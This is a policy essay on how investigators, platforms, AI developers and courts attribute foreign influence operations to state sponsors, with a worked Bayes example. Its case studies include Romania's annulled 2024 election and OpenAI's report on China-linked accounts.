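Americans also disagree about whether officials should talk to platforms about speech. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration, arguing that officials had pressed companies into removing lawful posts, many of them about Covid-19. In July 2023 a federal judge restricted officials' contact with the companies. Meta reported in November that the government had stopped sharing information on foreign election interference with the company in July.

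In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the suit by six votes to three because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries or was likely to injure them again. The majority did not decide when persuasion becomes unlawful pressure. Officials could resume their tips but had little guidance on how forceful those tips could be.

The critics' best example is a genuine news story that platforms restricted. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms to expect stolen or forged material from foreign governments. When the New York Post published a story based on Hunter Biden's laptop weeks before the vote, Facebook limited its spread while it waited for fact-checkers, and Twitter blocked the link. The laptop was real, and the FBI had held it since 2019. A general warning from an agency with power over the companies was enough to make them suspicious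 of the story, without an order to suppress it.

Critics add that foreign and domestic speech are hard to separate. Americans repost foreign operators' comments, and operators copy Americans' complaints. When Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence agencies' main unit for this work, Republican supporters argued that the center's efforts against foreign disinformation had suppressed conservatives' free speech, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*.

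Defenders reply that only governments can see intercepted messages and many foreign payments, so without their tips companies will keep finding accounts and contractors but not sponsors. They add that a company can check a tip and ignore it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, wants the government to track foreign campaigns and alert platforms, and wants companies to publish regular reports on what they find. After an attempt to assassinate the president set off conspiracy theories, Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, gave CNN another reason, saying that the bigger danger is what Americans believe foreigners did. An agency that investigates properly can also establish that a suspected foreign operation is not one.

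Critics have a strong case against official warnings about a subject, such as a story that might turn out to be Russian, because a company can act on such a warning only by judging what people say. Their case is much weaker against a tip that a particular phone in St Petersburg runs forty accounts, because the company can verify that without judging what the accounts say. A rule that limited officials to tips that can be verified this way, with a record that courts or Congress could inspect, would answer much of the objection, though it would not reassure people who distrust the agency that chooses which phones to report.

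### What the United States closed

The second Trump administration largely took the critics' side. On 5 February 2025, her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's foreign influence task force, CBS News reported. The stated reasons included freeing resources for more pressing priorities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect elections, put on leave its staff working on foreign disinformation and a team of ten regional election security advisers, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

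In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its functions elsewhere in the intelligence community. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* described the center as the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference and called its dismantling a gift to America's adversaries. Related units at the State and Justice Departments closed the same year. Homeland Security Newswire's *Clear and Present Danger* notes that the administration also stopped funding a centre through which election officials shared information about security threats.

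Some of the work continued in other forms. By May 2026 two intelligence officials, Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, were jointly coordinating the agencies' work on election threats. They told congressional staff they would keep the existing procedure for notifying people about foreign interference.

The status of the Election Security Group was less clear. This joint team of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command shares intelligence on foreign interference and disrupts the people behind it. In past elections it was normally at work months before the vote. But *US cyber team hasn't been activated yet to protect midterm elections* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the general in charge of both organisations told senators he did not know whether the group had been set up. The NSA told Lyngaas that it had appointed an election lead. In May, The Record reported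 that the two organisations expected to bring the group back.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave that order in late September. The United States still had people who could find a foreign operation, but fewer who could tell others about it, because CISA had lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff. Senator Mark Warner asked how what the intelligence agencies found would now reach local election officials.

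His concern seems to have been justified. Two weeks after Hegseth's order, and less than three weeks before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who said that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening. These sources used to receive the help, and their accounts do not show that any particular operation escaped notice as a result.

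### France, the EU and outside researchers

France took the opposite approach in 2021 when it created VIGINUM, a specialised agency that works from publicly accessible material and does not intercept private communications. An ethics and scientific committee monitors its work. VIGINUM publishes technical reports in which outsiders can check many of the steps, as it did with BlackCore. This avoids some of the American difficulty because citizens can read the evidence instead of wondering what an official told a platform in private. But VIGINUM is part of the prime minister's services, so people may still be suspicious about which operations it exposes and when.

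The EU's Rapid Alert System has connected EU institutions and member states since 2019, so that one country can warn the others about a campaign. The European External Action Service (EEAS) publishes its cases and describes the methods in standardised terms. Neither arrangement gives the EU its own access to platforms' login data.

Since 29 October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to the EU, including risks to elections. The platforms must also give qualified researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

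The vetted route is more useful for studying how an operation spread than for finding its sponsor during an election campaign. An application has to pass through a regulator, and the platform can object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The law also creates no general right to see the prompts held by AI developers. Outside the EU, researchers mostly depend on what companies choose to offer, and companies now offer less. X began charging for large-scale access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to follow public posts.

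### Is there a channel between AI developers?

Developers have one formal arrangement they could use to share this kind of information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed in writing to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The forum focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. There is no public evidence that members use the agreement to compare influence operators' accounts.

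Publicly documented sharing about influence operations consists of tips between particular companies and links found by reading a competitor's report. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention sharing indicators with industry partners, usually without naming the partners or describing the results. OpenAI published the "A2Z" connection about six months after Anthropic's report and 16 months after its own original ban. OpenAI may have made the connection earlier and waited for its next report, but a company that learns of a returning operator from a publication can't act until that publication appears.

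Companies that release open-weight models have much less to contribute because they don't receive the prompts that users enter into downloaded copies. They therefore can't check those prompts against indicators that others share with them.

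## How much evidence is enough to name a sponsor?

Suppose investigators in Sudland have combined the prompts from the AI developer, the shared phone number from the platform, and an informant's description of an invoice made out to Norland's energy ministry. They now think the ministry is probably the sponsor. The platform could remove the two hundred accounts on much less evidence. A court would want to see the invoice and question the informant, and Sudland's foreign minister would want to know what happens if the informant is lying.

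### Why "likely" and "high confidence" are different

Investigators express uncertainty in two ways. Words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" give the probability that a statement is true. A confidence level describes the evidence behind the judgment, including its quality and how much is missing.

An analyst may think something is likely but have low confidence in that estimate. If her only evidence is an anonymous phone call accusing a ministry, she might put the probability at 70%, but a second call could change her mind completely. She can also have high confidence that the odds are even. If complete bank records show that one of two clients must have paid for the accounts, but don't indicate which, the probability is 50% for each and is unlikely to change.

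US intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. The British government's scale, which Smith and colleagues reproduce, defines "unlikely" more narrowly, as 25% to 35%. Under the US standards, analysts also should not put a probability word and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) takes its three confidence levels from American intelligence. High confidence generally requires high-quality information, or a question that allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or from doubtful sources. Microsoft gives no percentages and warns that even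 a high-confidence judgment can be wrong.

Others have since attached numbers to these grades, but inconsistently. Smith and colleagues, in a table comparing several scales, equate Microsoft's "high confidence" with 60% to 79% and list a "very high" grade that Microsoft's paper does not contain. In their own worked case, "high" means more than 80%. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the chance that a high-confidence finding is wrong could be as high as two in five or is less than one in five. Smith and colleagues advise investigators to define every grade they use, which would remove this ambiguity.

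In June 2026 OpenAI used "likely" for three judgments about Chinese operations without giving a percentage or a confidence level. It judged that the ChatGPT users were likely in China, that one group likely worked for a private company, and that two sets of X accounts likely belonged to one network. The judgment about the users' location rests at least partly on account data that only OpenAI can see, and the one about the X accounts on public reposts, so OpenAI used the same word for very different kinds of evidence.

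### How the frameworks grade a state's role

Pamment and Smith's 2022 grid of technical, behavioural and contextual evidence has spread widely. Björn Palmertz, who co-wrote a revised version at Lund University, lists Microsoft, Recorded Future and the EU's diplomatic service among those that have drawn on it, according to a summary of his talk (Palmertz (2025), in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*). He has an interest in the grid's success, but Microsoft's paper confirms that the company drew on it.

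Microsoft left classified sources and the legal and ethical assessment out of its attribution model. It expected to base most attributions on public data, sometimes adding its own. The model grades the evidence that a country was responsible, but has no scale to distinguish between ordering an operation, paying for it and merely tolerating it.

Smith and colleagues fill that gap in their 2026 test of the framework, a joint project of NATO's strategic communications centre and its Ukrainian counterpart. They adapt Healey's spectrum, the ten-step scale of state involvement in hacking, to influence operations. Its first two steps cover states that try to stop attacks. The others are:

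| Stage | The state's role | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| State-ignored | It knows about the operation and chooses not to act | Official awareness without action |
| State-encouraged | Outsiders run the operation, and the state encourages them as a matter of policy | Officials repeat the operation's claims |
| State-shaped | Outsiders run it with some state support | Informal contact with officials; messages that change with the official line |
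| State-coordinated | The state coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information, technical help |
| State-ordered | The state directs outsiders who act for it | Proof of command, with substantial money or technical support |
| State-rogue-conducted | Officials run it without their government's approval | Proof that the government did not authorise it |
| State-executed and state-integrated | The state runs it with its own staff and resources | Proof of direct official control |

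Anyone can collect evidence for the lower stages by reading speeches and watching state television. From "state-coordinated" upwards, investigators usually need private records.

The test case was a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications and the analytics company Osavul collected more than 130,000 messages about it from July to December 2023. They identified 86 clusters that they considered pro-Kremlin, each with at least six messages. In a sample of 50 clusters, Telegram channels had reposted the same material within one to three minutes of each other. Many posts came from the channel Politika Strany, and channels imitating local Ukrainian media reposted them. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 almost identical comments under posts by Ukrainian media. The wording matched templates distributed by another channel, Digital Army of Russia.

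Smith and colleagues rated the technical evidence moderate to high, and the behavioural and contextual evidence high. They concluded with high confidence that the campaign was somewhere between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated" by Russia.

The comment templates are the best evidence of organisation, because they show that a Russian channel supplied text that the accounts then posted. The contextual evidence deserves a lower rating, because the analysts selected the clusters partly for matching Kremlin propaganda, then counted the match as evidence of Russian involvement. Ukrainians also rank corruption among their main concerns, so they have their own reasons to complain about it.

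The upper end of the conclusion, "state-coordinated", is doubtful by the framework's own criteria. That label requires evidence such as contracts or technical help, and the analysts acknowledge that they had no direct record of payments or contracts. Amplification by state media and messages that follow the official line would also fit a campaign that Russia only encouraged. A state body from Ukraine, the campaign's target, helped write the assessment.

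*Influence Operations Researchers Want Guidance on Best Practice* (Jackson, 2022) describes a 2022 workshop where about thirty leading investigators and officials ranked the evidence differently. They gave the most weight to financial records, private chats in which people plan an operation, and shared advertising accounts or cryptocurrency wallets. They gave medium weight to working hours, habitual methods and server addresses. They gave the least weight to language patterns and content that agrees with a government's aims, which make up much of the contextual evidence that Smith and colleagues rated high.

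### Adding up the clues

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine clues. She starts with the prior odds that the suspect is responsible, which she estimates before seeing the new evidence. For each clue, she works out a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clue if the suspect is responsible divided by its probability if somebody else is. She then multiplies the prior odds by the ratios.

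Suppose Sudland's analyst has not yet heard about the invoice. Before considering her three clues, she thinks there is a 10% chance that Norland's energy ministry is behind the two hundred accounts. She gives 30% to other Norlanders, such as a private gas exporter, and 60% to people elsewhere. The prior odds for the ministry are therefore 1 to 9. Her clues are Norlandish idioms in the posts, activity during Norland's office hours, and a website on a server rented from a Norlandish company. All the numbers are invented.

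| Clue | Probability if the ministry did it | If other Norlanders did it | If people elsewhere did it | Likelihood ratio for the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norlandish idioms | 80% | 80% | 8% | 2.5 |
| Norland's office hours | 80% | 80% | 20% | 2 |
| Norlandish server | 60% | 60% | 6% | 2.5 |

Each ratio compares the ministry with all the other suspects together. For example, the ministry would produce the idioms 80% of the time and the other suspects 32% of the time on average, which gives a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying the three ratios gives 12.5, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 58%. The analyst writes that the ministry is "likely" responsible.

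She wrongly treats the clues as independent. If somebody other than the ministry writes with Norlandish idioms, that person is probably in Norland, and so probably works Norlandish hours and rents a Norlandish server. Once she has seen the idioms, the hours and the server mostly repeat the evidence that the operators are Norlanders.

She can avoid this by scoring each group of suspects separately. The ministry starts at 10, and multiplying by 80%, 80% and 60% leaves 3.84. The other Norlanders start at 30 and end at 11.52. People elsewhere start at 60 and end at 0.06. The ministry's share of the total is 25%, so it is probably not responsible. The clues almost rule out people elsewhere, but the other Norlanders are still three times as likely as the ministry, as they were at the start.

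The clues would still satisfy a common rule. Smith and colleagues found that robust attributions needed independent clues from at least two of the three categories of evidence, and the analyst has one from each. But clues from different categories can depend on the same fact, in which case they aren't independent.

A single clue that distinguishes the ministry from other Norlanders would help much more. Suppose the website is on a private machine that also runs the ministry's staff portal. If there is a 40% chance of finding this when the ministry is responsible and a 1% chance when anyone else is, the finding raises the probability that the ministry is responsible to about 93%, even if the analyst discards the original server clue.

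Smith and colleagues' own work contains a small example of double counting. Their table of evidence on fondfbr.ru, the website of a foundation that Prigozhin established, lists the site's free Let's Encrypt security certificates twice, both times as a sign that the owners wanted anonymity. Huge numbers of ordinary websites use the same certificates, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 even if an analyst counts them only once. The site's known connection to Prigozhin is far better evidence. Participants in the 2022 workshop also warned that several weak signals do not always add up to a strong one, and suggested passing uncertain leads to trusted partners instead.

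The result also depends on the prior odds, which can reflect an analyst's expectations. An analyst who started with a 50% chance that the ministry was the sponsor would reach a much higher probability from the same clues. Palmertz warns that analysts who expect foreign interference are especially prone to confirm it.

### What different decisions require

| Decision | What somebody has to establish | Usual standard |
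|---|---|---|
| Remove accounts | The accounts broke the platform's rules, for example by misrepresenting who runs them | The platform's own judgment |
| Publish a report | Whatever the report claims | No fixed standard, but a false claim may lead to a libel suit |
| Impose sanctions | The person or organisation meets the legal criteria, which may include supporting an operation | Lower than in a criminal trial |
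| Convict someone | A particular person committed a particular crime | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Hold a state responsible | The conduct legally belongs to the state and broke an international obligation | Higher for graver accusations |

A platform can remove accounts without naming a sponsor, as many participants in the 2022 workshop pointed out. Independent researchers at Jackson's workshop said they could publish tentative attributions if they labelled them clearly. Company and government representatives said they usually named a sponsor only when highly confident, because they faced greater legal and political risks.

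Sanctions require more evidence, but governments can keep some of it secret. American courts generally defer to the Treasury if its file, which may be partly classified, gives a rational basis for the decision. The EU standard is well short of criminal proof. The Court of Justice ruled in 2013, in a terrorism case, that sanctions need a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and that the authorities must substantiate at least one adequate reason if the person challenges them.

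Prosecutors have to show their evidence to the accused, so they may drop a case even when they believe it is strong. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians, the Internet Research Agency and two other companies over interference in the 2016 election. One company, Concord Management and Consulting, hired American lawyers and demanded the government's evidence. Prosecutors dropped the case against Concord in March 2020, shortly before the trial, arguing that a trial risked exposing sensitive information to a company that would never face punishment.

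### When is a state legally responsible?

The usual legal tests come from articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. An influence operation can be connected to a state in two main ways.

The first concerns state organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence services. What their officials do in an official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If employees of Norland's energy ministry ran the accounts as part of their work, Norland would be responsible whether or not the government had approved them. A state can therefore still be legally responsible for an operation in Healey's "rogue" category.

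The second covers private people and companies. Their conduct counts as the state's if they carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control strictly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of "overall control", which the International Court declined in 2007 to apply to state responsibility.

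An invoice may not be enough to name a ministry as the sponsor. An invoice for "marketing services" shows that the ministry paid a contractor, but not what the ministry asked for. A contract for two hundred false accounts would be much better evidence because it would contain the ministry's instructions.

The published evidence on Politology, the influence network formerly run by the Wagner Group, also fails this test, because no document shows the SVR ordering a particular broadcast in Bangui. The evidence on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise comes closer, since the US Treasury says a GRU officer directed the staff's operations. That would be direction by a state organ, if the unpublished evidence supports the Treasury's claim.

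Healey's spectrum does not follow these legal boundaries. "State-encouraged" and "state-shaped" operations would normally fail the second test, and many "state-coordinated" ones probably would too. For a state to be legally responsible, the operation must be attributable to it and must also break an international obligation. An operation generally breaks the rule against intervening in another country's affairs only if it is coercive, and governments disagree about when covert persuasion is coercive. A government can protest or impose sanctions under its own laws without settling this point.

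### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court had only days to consider evidence of interference in the 2024 presidential election. It confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. The president declassified intelligence documents on 4 December, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative. The run-off was two days away, and Romanians abroad had already begun voting.

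The Ziare.com chronology *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026) reports that the documents described coordinated promotion of Călin Georgescu, suspicious campaign funding and methods typical of state actors. They did not publicly establish the full chain of command. Observator News' *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024?*, which summarizes a Bloomberg analysis, describes five partly redacted documents that blamed a "state actor". Germany and the United States later pointed to Russia.

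Many accounts, including Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence*, treat Russian interference as the reason for the annulment. President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, rejected this in November 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*, he said the court had acted because of opaque funding, unlabelled political advertising and misuse of social media. He wrote on X that the ruling did not refer to Russian influence and that it made no legal difference whether the actor was a state. In the same post, which the Bulgarian article *Руско влияние от поне 10 години* (2026) reproduces, he also called the 2024 election an episode in Russia's hybrid war against European democracies.

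The court did not need to identify a sponsor, because Georgescu had declared no campaign spending and somebody had clearly paid for his promotion. For the same reason, Snoop's discovery that a governing party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns weakens the case against Russia more than it weakens the finding about undeclared funding.

The evidence of coordination was incomplete when the court ruled. HotNews.ro's *Nicușor Dan* reports that Dan acknowledged that nobody could have analysed all the social media activity in 24 hours and that the court had relied on "serious indications". TikTok later counted 27,000 accounts acting in coordination. That figure supports the suspicion of manipulation, but it came too late for the candidates to contest before the ruling and does not show who ran the accounts.

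The president of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission, the organisation's advisory body on constitutional law, when a court may annul an election. The Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) answered in general terms and did not assess the facts of the Romanian case (Council of Europe, *Conditions and legal standards*, 2025).

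The Venice Commission said that a decision to annul an election must state precisely which violations occurred and what the evidence is. The decision must not rest solely on classified intelligence, which judges may use only as context. The commission also said that affected candidates must be able to submit evidence and arguments, and that a court acting on its own initiative must explain why the irregularities may have changed the outcome. It considered requiring proof that they did too demanding, but wanted "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. It thought that foreign influence could damage an election as much as domestic violations, but warned that success on social media is not in itself a violation.

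Romania had declassified its documents, so the court did not rely on wholly secret papers. But the public could see only partly redacted summaries, not the intelligence behind them, so much of the commission's concern about verification remains. To address that concern in other public attributions, investigators can use intelligence to decide where to look, then build the public case on evidence that others can examine.

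Later court cases have not settled who was behind the campaign. The European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible, which is not a ruling on the evidence. In March 2026 a Bucharest appeal court excluded much of the evidence in a separate criminal case against him because prosecutors had obtained it unlawfully, according to La Verità's *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l’annullamento delle elezioni*, an Italian article sympathetic to him. That case concerns alleged crimes against the constitutional order, so the exclusion does not show that the TikTok campaign was genuine.

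### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Critics object that a company can accuse a government based on records that nobody else may see, as OpenAI did when it linked the "cyber special operations" user to Chinese law enforcement.

Those who withhold evidence usually argue that publishing it would expose personal data, investigators' methods and governments' sources. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in 2018 that international law did not oblige a state to publish its evidence when it blamed another state for hacking.

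These are good reasons to withhold an IP address or an informant's name, but they don't justify withholding every description of the evidence. Smith and colleagues recommend that each major claim come with a confidence range, the categories of evidence behind it and an explanation of the gaps. OpenAI could have said whether it linked the user to law enforcement through documents, login data or the user's own statements, with little risk of exposing its methods. Smith and colleagues also suggest secure facilities where vetted researchers could query platform data without taking copies. An outside reviewer could then confirm the finding before publication, though readers would still have to trust the reviewer.

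### OpenAI's interest in the data-centre debate

OpenAI had a stake in the operations it exposed in June 2026. One group of users had criticised data centres, which OpenAI needs. The other was connected to X accounts that had claimed, from late 2025, that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI, which called the claims "entirely false", was the investigator, the alleged victim and the company whose security was in question.

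Its evidence for that connection was modest. None of the accounts complaining about stolen data appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. But they repeatedly amplified accounts in the other group, and members of both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The accounts quoting it were all new, with few or no followers. This makes coordination plausible. OpenAI also thought X had suspended them independently of its own assessment, which supports the finding that the accounts were inauthentic but not that they were Chinese.

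OpenAI then argued from motive. It compared the posts with earlier campaigns against Western rare-earth companies, and noted that the posts appeared amid tariff disputes and a new Chinese economic plan that prioritised AI. Many people could have the same motive for criticising OpenAI, and the investigators at the 2022 workshop ranked evidence of motive lowest.

The findings were also politically useful to others. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected them to strengthen claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the findings echoed recent statements from the technology industry. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice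 Department to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion about data centres. It also cites a poll in which more than half of Americans supported a moratorium on building them, far more people than a few obscure posts could have persuaded.

In its defence, OpenAI published several facts that did not help its commercial case. It found almost no engagement with the posts, put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale and acknowledged that public concern was genuine. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told CyberScoop that the operators had jumped on the bandwagon of an existing domestic debate. A commercial interest probably affects which cases a company publishes, and how prominently, more than whether it invents prompts. But it is still a good reason to have someone else check the evidence, and to read the company's description of the facts separately from its language about "democratic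 AI".

### Are Western companies harder on rivals?

Most AI developers and platforms that publish reports on influence operations are American, and they name Russia, China and Iran most often. Those governments may run more operations that use these services. Some of the difference could come from how companies look for operations. OpenAI and Anthropic block several rival countries, so a user there who connects through a VPN is already breaking the rules, while an operator in Paris or Washington looks like any other customer. Companies also want government contracts at home, and an intelligence agency is more likely to send them tips about its adversaries than about its own operations.

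Companies sometimes name Western-linked actors. In December 2020, Facebook removed a network that it linked to people associated with the French military. In 2022, Meta linked another network, aimed mainly at Central Asia and the Middle East, to people associated with the US military. OpenAI and Meta named the Israeli firm STOIC, and Anthropic named the French agency LKM. VIGINUM traced a campaign in France to BlackCore despite France's ties with Israel, and Citizen Lab judged that an Israeli agency was most likely behind PRISONBREAK.

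These examples refute the claim that Western investigators never expose allies, but they don't show that investigators apply the same standard to everyone, because outsiders can't count the cases that companies found but didn't publish. Companies could make the comparison easier by publishing how many operations they closed without naming a country, and by using the same confidence scale for all of them. If evidence about a user's employer justifies only "individuals associated with" the American military, evidence of the same quality should not be used to name "the Chinese state" in another case.

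### When to publish, and what naming achieves

Investigators can send a platform a private tip instead of publicly accusing a sponsor or staying silent. Participants in the 2022 workshop thought that a high risk of harm could justify sharing a less certain finding this way, provided the investigator stated the confidence level. Publication can warn the public and build support for new policies, but it can also create disproportionate alarm. News coverage of "Data Center Bandwagon" almost certainly reached far more people than the operation's posts did.

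Palmertz argues that naming an operator shows that investigators can detect it and may force it to spend money on new methods. He also warns that operators may treat exposure as proof of success and increase their efforts. This is expert opinion, but there are examples of both effects. CopyCop changed its American hosting after publicity, and BlackCore took down its websites after reporters asked questions. But the political scientist Thomas Rid found from leaked documents that the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor behind Doppelganger, used Western coverage of its work to impress its clients.

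Several operations came back after being named. The operators of Storm-2035 and "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT, and CopyCop launched new sites after American sanctions against an organisation that supported it. These cases may make naming look less effective than it is, because investigators notice operators who return and seldom learn about those who give up.

There are few measurements of how exposure affects these operations. The best one in the cases covered here is that supposedly American accounts posted less after X labeled them as based elsewhere. The labels did not name sponsors, and many of the accounts were probably commercial. A government trying to influence an election may be less sensitive to embarrassment than a cryptocurrency seller.

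Naming a country without a convincing public account can also do damage at home. By 3 December 2026, Dan had changed or abandoned his deadline for a full report on the Romanian election at least six times, according to *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) describes a country where each side has its own version of events and trust in institutions has fallen. Septimius Parvu of the think tank Expert Forum told Swissinfo that distrust had spread from politicians to elections themselves. The annulment, the ban on Georgescu's second candidacy and the delay in the report overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate.
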